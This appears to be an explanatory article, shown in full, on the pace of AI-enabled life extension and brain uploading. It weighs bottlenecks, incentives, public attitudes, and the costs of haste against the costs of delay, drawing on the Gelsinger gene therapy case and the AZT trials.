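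Late problems would show up sooner in uploads than in people, because an emulation running at five times human speed could live through five years in one. But a shortage of microscopes could delay safe uploading more than the law does, because scanning 300 brains would take 4.8 million microscope-years. A fleet of 64,000 microscopes could scan four brains a year, and if the fleet doubled every year, it would reach 300 after nearly six years.

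### Would people choose to go fast?

Governments have a financial reason to hurry. Amodei expects longer healthy lives to ease the cost of pensions and medical care, because more people would be fit to work. But he has called the system for making AI policy "slow and rickety", and officials usually get more blame for approving something disastrous than for delaying a cure.

AI developers would profit from curing ageing, but they may not give every laboratory full access to an AI that can redesign living things, because the same AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei thinks such risks may arrive soon.

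The public may be less eager for radical life extension than enthusiasts assume. In a 2013 Pew survey, 56% of American adults said they wouldn't want treatment that let them live to 120 or beyond, and 38% said they would. Those answers might change if people saw healthy 110-year-olds, and people who don't want the treatment needn't stop others from having it.

One argument for deliberate delay is that haste can set a field back. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old whose inherited liver disease was largely under control, died four days after receiving an experimental gene therapy in Pennsylvania. Regulators halted other trials, investors left, and the field took years to recover. Slower progress would also give societies time to make decisions, some of them hard to reverse, about who gets treated first, what rights an upload has, and how to remove a dictator who doesn't age.

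But about 60 million people die every year, perhaps two-thirds of them from causes linked to ageing. If a treatment could prevent a tenth of those ageing-related deaths, each year's delay would mean about four million more deaths. These deaths are as real as one caused by an experiment, though less visible.

How long a patient should wait for a safer treatment depends heavily on their risk of dying in the meantime. Suppose a new treatment has a 3% chance of killing the patient, and two more years of research would remove that risk. An 80-year-old has about a 10% chance of dying in those two years and should probably take the treatment now. A 30-year-old's chance is about 0.3%, so waiting is much safer.

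The history of AZT, the first HIV drug, supports treating the sickest first. In 1986, researchers stopped its main trial early, after 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on the drug. Regulators approved AZT within months. The drug also improved immune cell counts in infected people who still felt well. But in a later trial that followed 1,749 such people for about three years, those who started the drug early lived no longer than those who waited.
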